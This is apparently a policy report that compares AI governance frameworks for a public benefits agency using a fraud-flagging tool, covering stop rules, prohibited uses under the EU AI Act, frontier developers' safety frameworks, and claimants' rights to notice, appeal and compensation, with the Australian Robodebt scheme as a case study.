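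*Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) compares four documents across four phases, including the UK's AI Playbook, guidance for central government departments. It rates coverage of an activity as "dense" if the document describes the activity, explains how to do it and indicates who is responsible. Coverage is "partial" if the document names the activity without giving enough detail, and "implicit" if a reader can only infer it.

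| Phase | NIST framework | OECD principles | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Going live | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| In operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Learning across organisations | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

Coverage is strong before deployment but weak at launch, when staff should record what normal performance looks like, and weak on sharing lessons between organisations. None of the 16 cells is coded "absent", so checking only whether each document mentioned each phase would have found no gaps. Chakraborty first tried three codes, then added a fourth to separate activities that were only named from those described in detail.

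The findings warrant caution because this is a concept paper and Chakraborty did all the coding alone. Chakraborty also runs a company that builds tools for going live and for monitoring, and declares this as a material conflict of interest. The two phases with the least coverage in the coding are the ones that Chakraborty's proposed model adds to existing practice. Still, the paper gives a reason and a source reference for every cell, so a sceptical reader can redo the coding, which most crosswalks don't allow.

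"Dense" is also a lower standard than "full". NIST's coverage before deployment is dense under Chakraborty's definition, but bias testing under Measure 2.11 is rated thin in the table above. Chakraborty judged a whole phase and did not require a deadline or a consequence. Two studies can therefore rate the same document differently without either misreading it.

Testing also dominates in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025). The paper extracted 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents and sorted all but 16 of them into 23 groups.

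| Group | Measures | Documents, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | 5 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Conflict-of-interest protections | 8 | 3 |

The documents contain almost seven measures on testing for every one that helps users understand, challenge or seek redress for what a system does. Whistleblowing has fewer measures than user recourse but appears in more documents. The number of documents is the safer guide to whether a subject is widely overlooked, because the number of measures depends heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two of the 13 documents, NIST's Generative AI Profile and a UK government paper on frontier AI, supplied 373 of the 831 measures.

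The sample leans towards companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, so it is weaker evidence about documents written for a benefits agency. Saeri and colleagues add that a measure's frequency does not show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, using scores for 684 US federal documents on 24 risks. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described measures and procedures in some detail, typically in at least a paragraph. The depth of coverage for a risk is the share of documents scoring 3 among those that mention it.

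| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44.2% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 42.5% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 29.3% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |

None of the 24 risks reached a depth of 50%. Security is the clearest example of broad but shallow coverage, since nearly half of all documents mention it but only about one in nine describes what to do in any detail. Over-reliance, which would include caseworkers approving flags without reading them, appears in only 82 documents, most of which cover it briefly.

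*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives examples of thin coverage in individual sentences. It reviews NIST's guidance, the UK data-protection toolkit and an EU self-assessment list line by line, and identifies 136 passages that could leave a system insecure if an organisation followed them as written. Of the 78 in NIST's guidance, 32 describe processes without enough instructions and 20 are ambiguously worded. One passage refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and another calls for regular tracking without specifying how often. The EU list has only 28 such passages, but it is narrower and more general, so the lower count does not show that it is safer.

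A fifth study, *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026), identified ten causes of failure inside public bodies and rated how well five frameworks covered each. Only six of the 50 ratings were full, while 23 were partial and 21 were none. All five frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, were rated none on both staff using AI tools without approval and "alert fatigue", where security staff receive so many warnings that they miss the real ones. The researchers drew the ten causes from their reading of the literature and have not yet tested them through interviews or case studies.

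### Mistakes that distort a comparison

Counting a mention as coverage makes a document look stronger than it is. If the officer did this with the federal documents, security would appear to have 332 sets of safeguards instead of 73. To avoid this mistake, Hung and colleagues required a document to address the risk itself. A document that described a committee, for example, counted as covering the risk of failed governance only if it explained how such a committee might fail.

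The opposite mistake is to count partial coverage as no coverage. Salahuddin and colleagues write that unclear responsibility for staff use of AI remains "unaddressed" in all five frameworks, but in their own table they rate coverage of this issue as partial in every one.

Percentages can also mislead. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The paper defines this figure as the share of logged concerns that the researchers rated high-risk or worse. The calculation leaves out passages that raised no concern, so it cannot show how much of the framework works. The paper is also inconsistent about the figure. It gives 56.41% elsewhere, and its listed ratings (49 of 78) come to about 63%. The paper's detailed notes on ambiguous wording are more useful to a buyer than the percentage.

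A comparison should also distinguish documents by legal force. Hung and colleagues included proposed as well as enacted documents and gave a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive action, which they acknowledge may misrepresent coverage. A detailed bill that never passed would score 3 even though it has no legal force. Saeri and colleagues' 13 documents likewise range from voluntary guidance and research papers to a California bill. Weighting documents by legal force would not help much, since nobody knows how many voluntary guidelines equal one statute. A better method is to record each document's legal force in its own column and count binding and voluntary duties separately.

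Automated extraction can save weeks of work, but its errors are hard to see in a finished table. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract measures from documents, the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so people ended up doing the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, which a person then reviewed. Hung and colleagues relied on classifications by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done best in a trial on six documents, and they call for more extensive validation.

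Those trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. An officer can find out whether they do by checking a sample in both directions. Tracing 30 rows back to the source will reveal duties the model invented or merged, but not duties it omitted, because those have no row. To find omissions, the officer also has to read a few pages of the source and look for each duty in the table.

People make such errors too. Salahuddin and colleagues give NIST's framework full marks on opaque decisions because of its "Explain function", but the framework's only functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The nearest provision, Measure 2.9, calls for explaining, validating and documenting the model but doesn't specify who should do this, how or when, so it counts as thin under the three codes used above. One table in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* swaps the totals for NIST and the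 EU list, so anyone who copied only that table would wrongly conclude that the EU list had 78 problems.

### Whether an omission is really a division of labour

NIST's defenders could object that many of these gaps are deliberate and harmless. No single appeal deadline would suit every sector, so NIST leaves such duties to the law. Govern 1.1 calls for organisations to ensure that legal and regulatory requirements "involving AI are understood, managed, and documented". On this view, a general framework should not be faulted for lacking an appeal deadline.

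For appeals in a US benefits agency, other law already largely supplies the duty. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer people on welfare a hearing before ending their payments, although it later allowed the hearing to come after payments end for disability benefits. These rights apply whether a person or a machine picked out the claim. The officer should leave Measure 3.3 coded as thin, but note that other law supplies the duty and cite the rule.

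The same point weakens some findings about missing coverage. Hung and colleagues compared federal documents with the views of 272 experts, who rated finance as extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud. Only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. The study rescales the experts' 1-to-5 ratings to run from 0 to 1, so finance gets a 1, and subtracting the 0.20 share of documents leaves a gap of 0.80. But the documents come from a collection that mostly excludes general laws, and banks were subject to fraud rules long before anyone used AI. Hung and colleagues warn that the score measures relative attention and does not prove that regulation is missing.

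Govern 1.1 can only do this if the organisation checks the laws that apply. The phrase "involving AI" could lead a team to search only for AI laws and overlook a right to a hearing that dates from 1970. The crosswalk doesn't help much, because it matches Govern 1.1 to general headings on the organisation's context, objectives and AI policy. A supplier that says it has met Govern 1.1 should be able to list the laws it checked, including those that don't mention AI.

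The objection is much weaker for shutdown. US law has no general rule on how many wrong flags a benefits tool may produce before the agency must turn it off. Neither NIST nor OMB sets a limit, so there is one only if the agency sets it. A court might stop an unlawful practice, but only after somebody sued, and perhaps after thousands of people had lost money.

Whether discrimination law covers bias such as the interpreter gap depends on the country and on how its courts and government treat disparate impact. The law is also less useful if the authorities have stopped enforcing that part of it. The officer should record this gap as partly filled and ask a lawyer about the rest.

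Three questions usually settle whether the law already requires a safeguard that a framework leaves out. The first is whether the law applies to this organisation and this decision today. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until December 2027. The second is whether the law requires the same action at the same point. A right to sue after the harm is a poor substitute for a test before launch. The third is whether someone who can enforce the law knows enough to do so. A claimant who never learns that a tool flagged the claim is unlikely to challenge the tool. If any answer is no, the agency has to write the duty into its own policy or its contract with the supplier.

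Even where the objection succeeds, the supplier's claim to follow NIST is no more reassuring. If the firm duties are all in the law, the officer needs evidence that the supplier and the agency obey the law, and following the framework does not provide that evidence.

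## Deciding whether to use a system and when to stop it

An agency that wants a limit on wrong flags has to set its own. It also has to decide whether to use the tool at all, and NIST gives more advice than rules on that decision.

### Whether the agency should have the tool

A company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, but a public body usually needs a law that permits it to act. NIST wrote its framework for both, so an agency's team could thoroughly check the legal requirements involving AI under Govern 1.1 without asking which statute lets the agency score claimants using, say, their tax records.

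Human-rights law, especially in Europe, adds two further tests, necessity and proportionality. A system is necessary if the agency could not reach the same aim in a less harmful way, and proportionate if the gain justifies the harm that remains. In 2020 a court in The Hague applied these ideas to SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it did not fairly balance that aim against people's right to a private life.

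NIST comes close to these tests in a few places. Besides the go/no-go decision after Map, it asks organisations to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and should proceed (Manage 1.1). Manage 2.1 adds that they should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems". In its Playbook, NIST describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice, but it does not say which result should lead to a refusal.

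The comparison can change the decision. Suppose the benefits agency could instead match claims against payroll records, with no AI involved.

| | Payroll match | AI tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds found in a year | 1,200 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 600 | 4,900 | 4,300 |

The tool flags about three honest people for each fraud it finds when compared with doing nothing, but almost 11 for each extra fraud when compared with the payroll match. The agency might still want the tool, for instance if the extra 400 cases included organised gangs stealing large sums, but it would have to justify that choice in writing.

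### Forbidden uses

NIST's framework has no list of forbidden uses. The EU's AI Act has one in Article 5, and a developer cannot escape it by adding safeguards or doing more paperwork. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, notes. In outline, they cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
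- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
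- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

The benefits tool would probably pass if it used only information relevant to the claim. If the agency added claimants' parking fines and social-media posts, and treated people worse because of them, it would risk breaking the ban on social scoring. That ban covers bad treatment that is based on behaviour in an unrelated context or is out of proportion to the behaviour.

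The police ban has large exceptions. If national law allows it, police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data. Searching recorded footage later falls outside the ban, although the Act classifies it as high-risk.

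Civil-liberties groups have reason to worry about how broadly police will interpret these exceptions. Still, the emergency procedure is better drafted than any guidance on stopping a system in NIST's framework, because it has a trigger, an outside decision-maker, a deadline and a consequence.

A ninth prohibition, on "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than double the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties.

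Under the provisional deal reached in May, a developer could break the EU's ban on nudification apps either by selling a system intended to make nudified images or by selling one without reasonable measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The ban is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing people in photographs, but harder to apply to a general image generator, because someone has to decide how often its protections may fail. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable protections, but an inspector would still need to judge whether they were good enough.

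The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include this ban. The Council, which represents EU governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Parliament put forward an equivalent. Legislators can only ban harms they have noticed, so an organisation should keep its own list of banned uses. The benefits agency's list might forbid anyone to stop a payment based on the tool's output alone, or to pass the tool's scores to the immigration authorities.

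### A limit that would stop the tool

Suppose the agency redesigns its claim form, and the tool starts counting a blank optional box as a sign of fraud. The share of honest claims it wrongly flags rises from 5% to 8%, while it catches as many frauds as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims flagged | 4,900 | 7,840 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24.6% | 16.9% |
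| Files for caseworkers to read each week | 125 | 182 |

Only about one flag in six is now right. But the agency's risk tolerance is 1,000 honest claimants *investigated* a year, and if caseworkers still catch nine in ten wrong flags, only 784 honest claimants will be investigated. The agency could truthfully report that the tool is within its risk tolerance, which is what Measure 2.6 calls for.

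That report assumes caseworkers can read 45% more files just as carefully. If they catch only seven wrong flags in ten, 2,352 honest people will be investigated. The agency might not discover this for months, because NIST sets no deadline for checking, and could then respond by raising its tolerance.

A stop rule avoids these problems by measuring the tool directly:

> If the tool wrongly flags more than 6% of honest claims in any calendar month, the director of claimant protection must switch off its flags within one working day.

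The agency handles about 8,167 honest claims a month. At its usual error rate of 5%, the tool wrongly flags about 408 of them, and the rule allows 490. Chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about 20, so a tool working normally would almost never exceed the limit. If the rate rose to 8%, the tool would wrongly flag about 653 claims and exceed the limit in the first full month.

The agency cannot rely on caseworkers' decisions to measure how many flags are wrong, because a caseworker who approves flags without checking them will record wrong flags as correct. Someone outside the team should reread a random 200 of the month's flagged files. If 166 of those flags (83%) are wrong and the tool produced 787 flags that month, then about 653 of the month's flags were wrong. The estimated error rate will usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate.

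The share of claims flagged gives an earlier but cruder warning, and a computer can count it every day. The tool normally flags 6.5% of all claims, and after the change to the form it flags 9.4%. A real wave of fraud could also raise the share, so a rise should lead to an early rereading of files, and the decision to stop the tool should wait for the results.

The rule also needs a condition for restarting, or staff could switch the tool back on the next morning. For example, the agency could run the repaired tool for a month without showing caseworkers its flags, and restart it only if the error rate stayed below 6%. Govern 1.7 helps here because it calls for procedures to phase out systems safely. The agency also needs another way to choose files while the tool is off.

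### Someone who has to say no

Manage 1.1 begins "A determination is made" but does not specify who makes it. An organisation could satisfy Govern 2.3, on executive responsibility, and Manage 2.4, on deactivation, by naming a person who is allowed but not required to stop the tool.

A person with the power to stop a system can have good reasons not to do so. If the head of a fraud programme must meet a yearly target for frauds found, switching off the tool in November could mean missing the target. It is safer to give the decision to somebody with no fraud target and to state when that person *must* refuse or withdraw the tool. A deputy should have the same duty, since limits can be broken while that person is on holiday. OMB's requirement that agencies stop using non-compliant AI is no substitute, because it does not depend on how many people the tool harms.

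### How AI developers limit themselves

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have a harder version of this problem, because their models might help someone make a biological weapon. Many have published safety frameworks describing the tests and protections they intend to use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 such companies, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks, meaning that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

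Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, compared the early versions with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that the companies had no well-defined risk tolerance, which could let risk grow steadily as models became more capable. In aviation, the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should also set the limit for AI, through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own limits until then.

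They would then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. Any two of these three numbers, the tolerance and the two thresholds, determine the third. The same is true of the benefits agency's tolerance of 1,000 wrongful investigations.

| Honest claims wrongly flagged | People flagged | Share of wrong flags caseworkers must catch |
|---|---|---|
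| 5% | 4,900 | 79.6% |
| 6% | 5,880 | 83.0% |
| 8% | 7,840 | 87.2% |

If rereading shows that caseworkers catch only 80%, the agency can safely run the tool at 5% but not at 6%.

Few developers come close to this standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Thresholds fall under "risk analysis and evaluation", one of four equally weighted areas. The table also includes newer safety-framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026.

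| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk analysis and evaluation | July 2026 grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | – |
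| Magic | 11% | 14% | – |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | – |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that at least one competitor has already promised to follow.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get round them. But ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. As with NIST's framework, readers can learn a lot about how the decision is made, but not what would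 lead to a decision against going ahead.

Companies' policies look stronger when judged by whether they mention halting development than by how firmly they commit to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that the policies share. METR found these conditions in eight of 12 policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). But when Stelling and colleagues assessed how firm the commitments to halt were, no company scored above 50%. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

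These scores measure documents, so a careless company that promises a lot will outscore a careful one that publishes little. The researchers work for SaferAI, which produced the benchmark and helped write G42's framework. But they published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved third place.

Seven experts gave the July grades, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The grades are not directly comparable with the percentages, but the main criticism is the same: thresholds are "rarely quantitative". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also graded four companies with no published framework, giving Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous.

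Vague limits are also easier to weaken without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind once defined one of its thresholds partly as AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues could spot the change because the earlier text contained a number.

### The case against fixed limits

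The first complaint about numerical limits is that they can be falsely precise. Work by Anterola and colleagues, who want common thresholds for AI companies, shows how serious this problem can be. Their model of AI-assisted cyberattacks starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support any number.

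The benefits agency has much better data, with thousands of claims a month and a known answer for most of the files it checks. But in a small office with 100 honest claims a month, a tool with a true error rate of 5% would exceed the 6% limit by chance in nearly one month out of four, so the office should measure over a year or pool its results with other offices.

Some harms, such as the shame of a fraud investigation, are also hard to count, and an agency that watched only its error rate could miss them. It can add triggers that are not percentages, such as a mandatory review whenever a wrongly flagged claimant is evicted. Campos and colleagues similarly allow companies to describe a harm in words and put a number only on its probability. A limit on wrong flags will not capture everything that matters, but fewer wrong flags also mean fewer people are investigated.

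Stopping the tool also has a downside, because the agency would find fewer frauds. If it replaced the tool with random checks on the same number of files, it would find about 11 frauds a month instead of 133. With the payroll match as its fallback, it would find 100. The number of frauds missed therefore depends heavily on whether the agency kept an alternative ready, and it should work out that number before choosing the limit.

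An AI developer that stops a system can lose ground to a less careful competitor, and some developers have made their commitments depend on what rivals do. The competitive pressure is real, but if every company follows the least careful one, their limits will protect nobody. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, with a shared way to measure it, that companies could exceed. A regulator would probably need to enforce it.

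For the benefits tool, these objections justify choosing the number carefully and reviewing it once a year, but not going without one. For a model that might help cause a rare catastrophe, however, a firm list of conditions for stopping may be less misleading than a precise-looking probability.

### Model wording and evidence

The benefits agency could adopt the requirements below before it buys the tool. The numbers are examples, and another agency should replace them with figures from its own tests.

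| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The chief lawyer must identify the law that permits this use of claimants' data. | A signed opinion that cites the provision and predates the contract |
| The programme head must compare the tool with at least one non-AI method and justify any extra honest claimants flagged. | Results for both methods on the same past claims, with written reasons |
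| Nobody may stop a payment without a caseworker's decision, or use the scores for anything except choosing files to read. | System permissions, and logs showing who opened each file and who used the scores |
| The director of claimant protection must refuse to approve the tool if any requirement above is unmet, or if it wrongly flags more than 6% of honest claims in testing. | A dated decision with the test results attached |
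| The director must switch off the flags within one working day of learning that the monthly rate has exceeded 6%. An independent reviewer must report the rate by the tenth day of the next month. | Monthly reports on 200 reread files, the switch-off log and the record of a yearly drill |
| The director may restart the tool only after a month's trial, with its flags hidden from caseworkers, shows a rate below 6%. | Trial results and a signed approval |
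| Only the head of the agency may raise the limit, with published reasons, and never while the tool is off for breaking it. | A public record of every change, with dates |

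## Notice, appeal and compensation for people affected

A tool that stays within the 6% limit can still wrongly flag thousands of honest people a year, and switching it off doesn't help a claimant who has already missed a month's rent. That claimant needs to know that the agency used a tool, get reasons for the result, reach a human with the power to change it, keep receiving money in the meantime and, if the agency was wrong, receive compensation. None of the three main documents provides all of this.

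| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | None for the individual | None for the individual | Article 26(11) |
| Reasons | An explanation of the model, for governance (Measure 2.9) | None for the individual | Article 86, with exceptions |
| A human who can change the result | Ways to appeal (Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1), but no stated powers or deadline | A way to report harm, but no appeal | Overseers with authority (Article 26(2)), but no appeal |
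| A pause in the harm | None | None | None for the individual |
| Compensation | None | None | None |

### Notice and reasons

Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses a high-risk system from Annex III in decisions about people must tell them so. The European Commission's *Article 26* includes systems that only "assist in making decisions", so the benefits agency could not avoid the duty by arguing that its caseworkers make the decisions. But the article doesn't specify when or how to tell people. A sentence on page nine of the application form might be enough, though it would hardly help a claimant whose payments stop two years later.

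The duty begins on 2 December 2027, but many public bodies will have longer. The Digital Omnibus gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the 2027 date, unless the design changes significantly. An agency that starts using its tool next year could therefore leave claimants uninformed until August 2030 without breaking the Act.

A claimant would not learn from a general announcement of errors under NIST's Manage 4.3 that the tool had picked out her own claim. ISO/IEC 42001's information controls mostly concern users, who in this case are the caseworkers.

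According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This harm test favours claimants because it relies on their own view. However, EU or national law can restrict the right, and fraud detection is an obvious candidate for restriction. The agency might also argue that it stopped the payment because of a caseworker's reading of the file, not the tool's output.

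It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an agency could reply that it has no high-risk system to explain.

EU data-protection law already gives some people a right to reasons. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes a woman who was refused a phone contract because an algorithm judged her financially unreliable. The company cited trade secrets, but the EU's Court of Justice held that it had to explain the procedure and principles behind her result in a way she could understand. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that Article 86 applies only where this older right does not. The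 older right covers automated decisions, so Article 86 should be most useful where a human made the final decision.

An explanation is useful if it lets the claimant spot the mistake. Suppose the agency writes, "The tool selected your claim because you received two wage payments in March." A claimant who is paid every four weeks can reply that this happens once a year and that her income has not changed. A chart ranking the tool's 40 most important variables might satisfy Measure 2.9, but it would not help her spot the mistake.

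### A human with power, and a pause

An appeals desk that could only forward complaints to the supplier would arguably satisfy NIST's Measure 3.3, even though it could not change a decision itself. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes this problem in newer Australian government programmes, where a reviewer can order another assessment but the system still makes the new decision.

The AI Act requires human overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it gives claimants no right to take their case to those overseers. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, allows anyone who suspects a breach of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and might eventually act against the tool, but the article does not entitle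 the claimant to a new decision.

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, wants people to use their right to an explanation first, then their right to complain if the explanation suggests a breach. This order makes sense because a claimant who knows only that her payment stopped has little to put in a complaint. She would still need a separate appeal to get the payment back.

None of the three documents requires an agency to pause a decision while someone contests it. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk, and NIST's Manage 2.4 covers deactivation, but both apply to the system rather than to decisions already made with it. An agency could switch the system off in March and still be withholding payments it stopped in February. Other law sometimes provides this protection, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* does for US welfare payments.

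The frameworks also leave compensation to other law. NIST's references to recovery concern the organisation's recovery from an incident, and fines under the AI Act do not go to the people harmed. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that existing law already provides "effective remedies". That is optimistic, because EU data-protection law lets people claim damages for a breach, but a tool that works as designed and still makes a mistake may not have breached anything.

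### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used an automated method that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. The method took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work, and she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

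Robodebt used a simple formula, not AI in the usual sense. OMB's memo would exclude it, but Canada's directive would cover it. The case is still relevant because a wrongly accused person needs the same help whether the error comes from a formula or a machine-learning model. The public inquiry into the scheme warned that more sophisticated AI could have "even more disastrous effects", according to Information Age.

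The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes letters that referred to a difference between two income figures and asked recipients to check, confirm or update their details. LSJ reports that by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Many people paid, while others faced debt collectors or lost their tax refunds. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

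People could appeal, and some won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. The inquiry found that the department running the scheme "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging. According to The Canberra Times, the department also did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). So a person who appealed could clear a debt while thousands of others kept paying debts calculated in the same way.

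The scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019, but compensation took much longer. Victims received about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement. The inquiry then uncovered evidence their lawyers had not seen, including evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the lawyers reopened the case. A judge approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who asked for an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the ruling.

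About 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people affected registered for the new Robodebt settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Not everyone affected was eligible. The settlement averages A$3,800 per claimant, before any commission for the company that funded the case. Under the proposed terms, most people whose money the government had taken could choose a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750, while someone who proved a personal injury could receive up to A$50,000. Two of the mothers who addressed the court had sons who died by suicide after receiving notices. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly recovered.

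Robodebt's victims received letters and could appeal to a tribunal with real power, but they lacked clear reasons, a reliable pause in debt recovery and prompt compensation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the inquiry also found "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. NIST's framework would not have required the pause or the compensation, and its provision on explanation does not cover giving reasons to the individual.

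The worst failure was that nobody applied the tribunal's rulings to similar cases. The frameworks come closer to addressing this. NIST calls for appeals to feed into the evaluation of a system (Measure 3.3) and for developers or deployers to build "adjudicated feedback" into its design (Govern 5.2). Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter. An organisation that finds it has failed to meet a requirement must check for similar failures. But a department that insisted its debts were lawful would not have recorded a failure, and under either document it could have fixed the formula for future claimants without refunding anyone.

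### Kaminski's argument about risk regulation

The law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that gaps like these arise because lawmakers have chosen risk regulation. This approach relies on tools such as impact assessments, testing and mitigation, which governments also use for pollution and unsafe products. It usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to make it safer. It works best on harms that can be counted, and Kaminski thinks it tends to overlook other harms and the marginalised people who often suffer them. It usually does not compensate people for their injuries. It also lacks the feedback of tort law, in which lawsuits for damages give defendants a reason to change.

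For example, if the supplier of the benefits tool cut its error rate on honest claims from 5% to 4%, the tool would wrongly flag 980 fewer people a year. A risk manager could rightly call this a success, but it would do nothing for the 3,920 people the tool would still wrongly flag.

Kaminski's point about measurement is only partly right for NIST's framework. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and under Measure 3.2 they should consider ways to track those risks. The agency would therefore have to record that a fraud investigation is humiliating, but it would not have to do anything for the person investigated.

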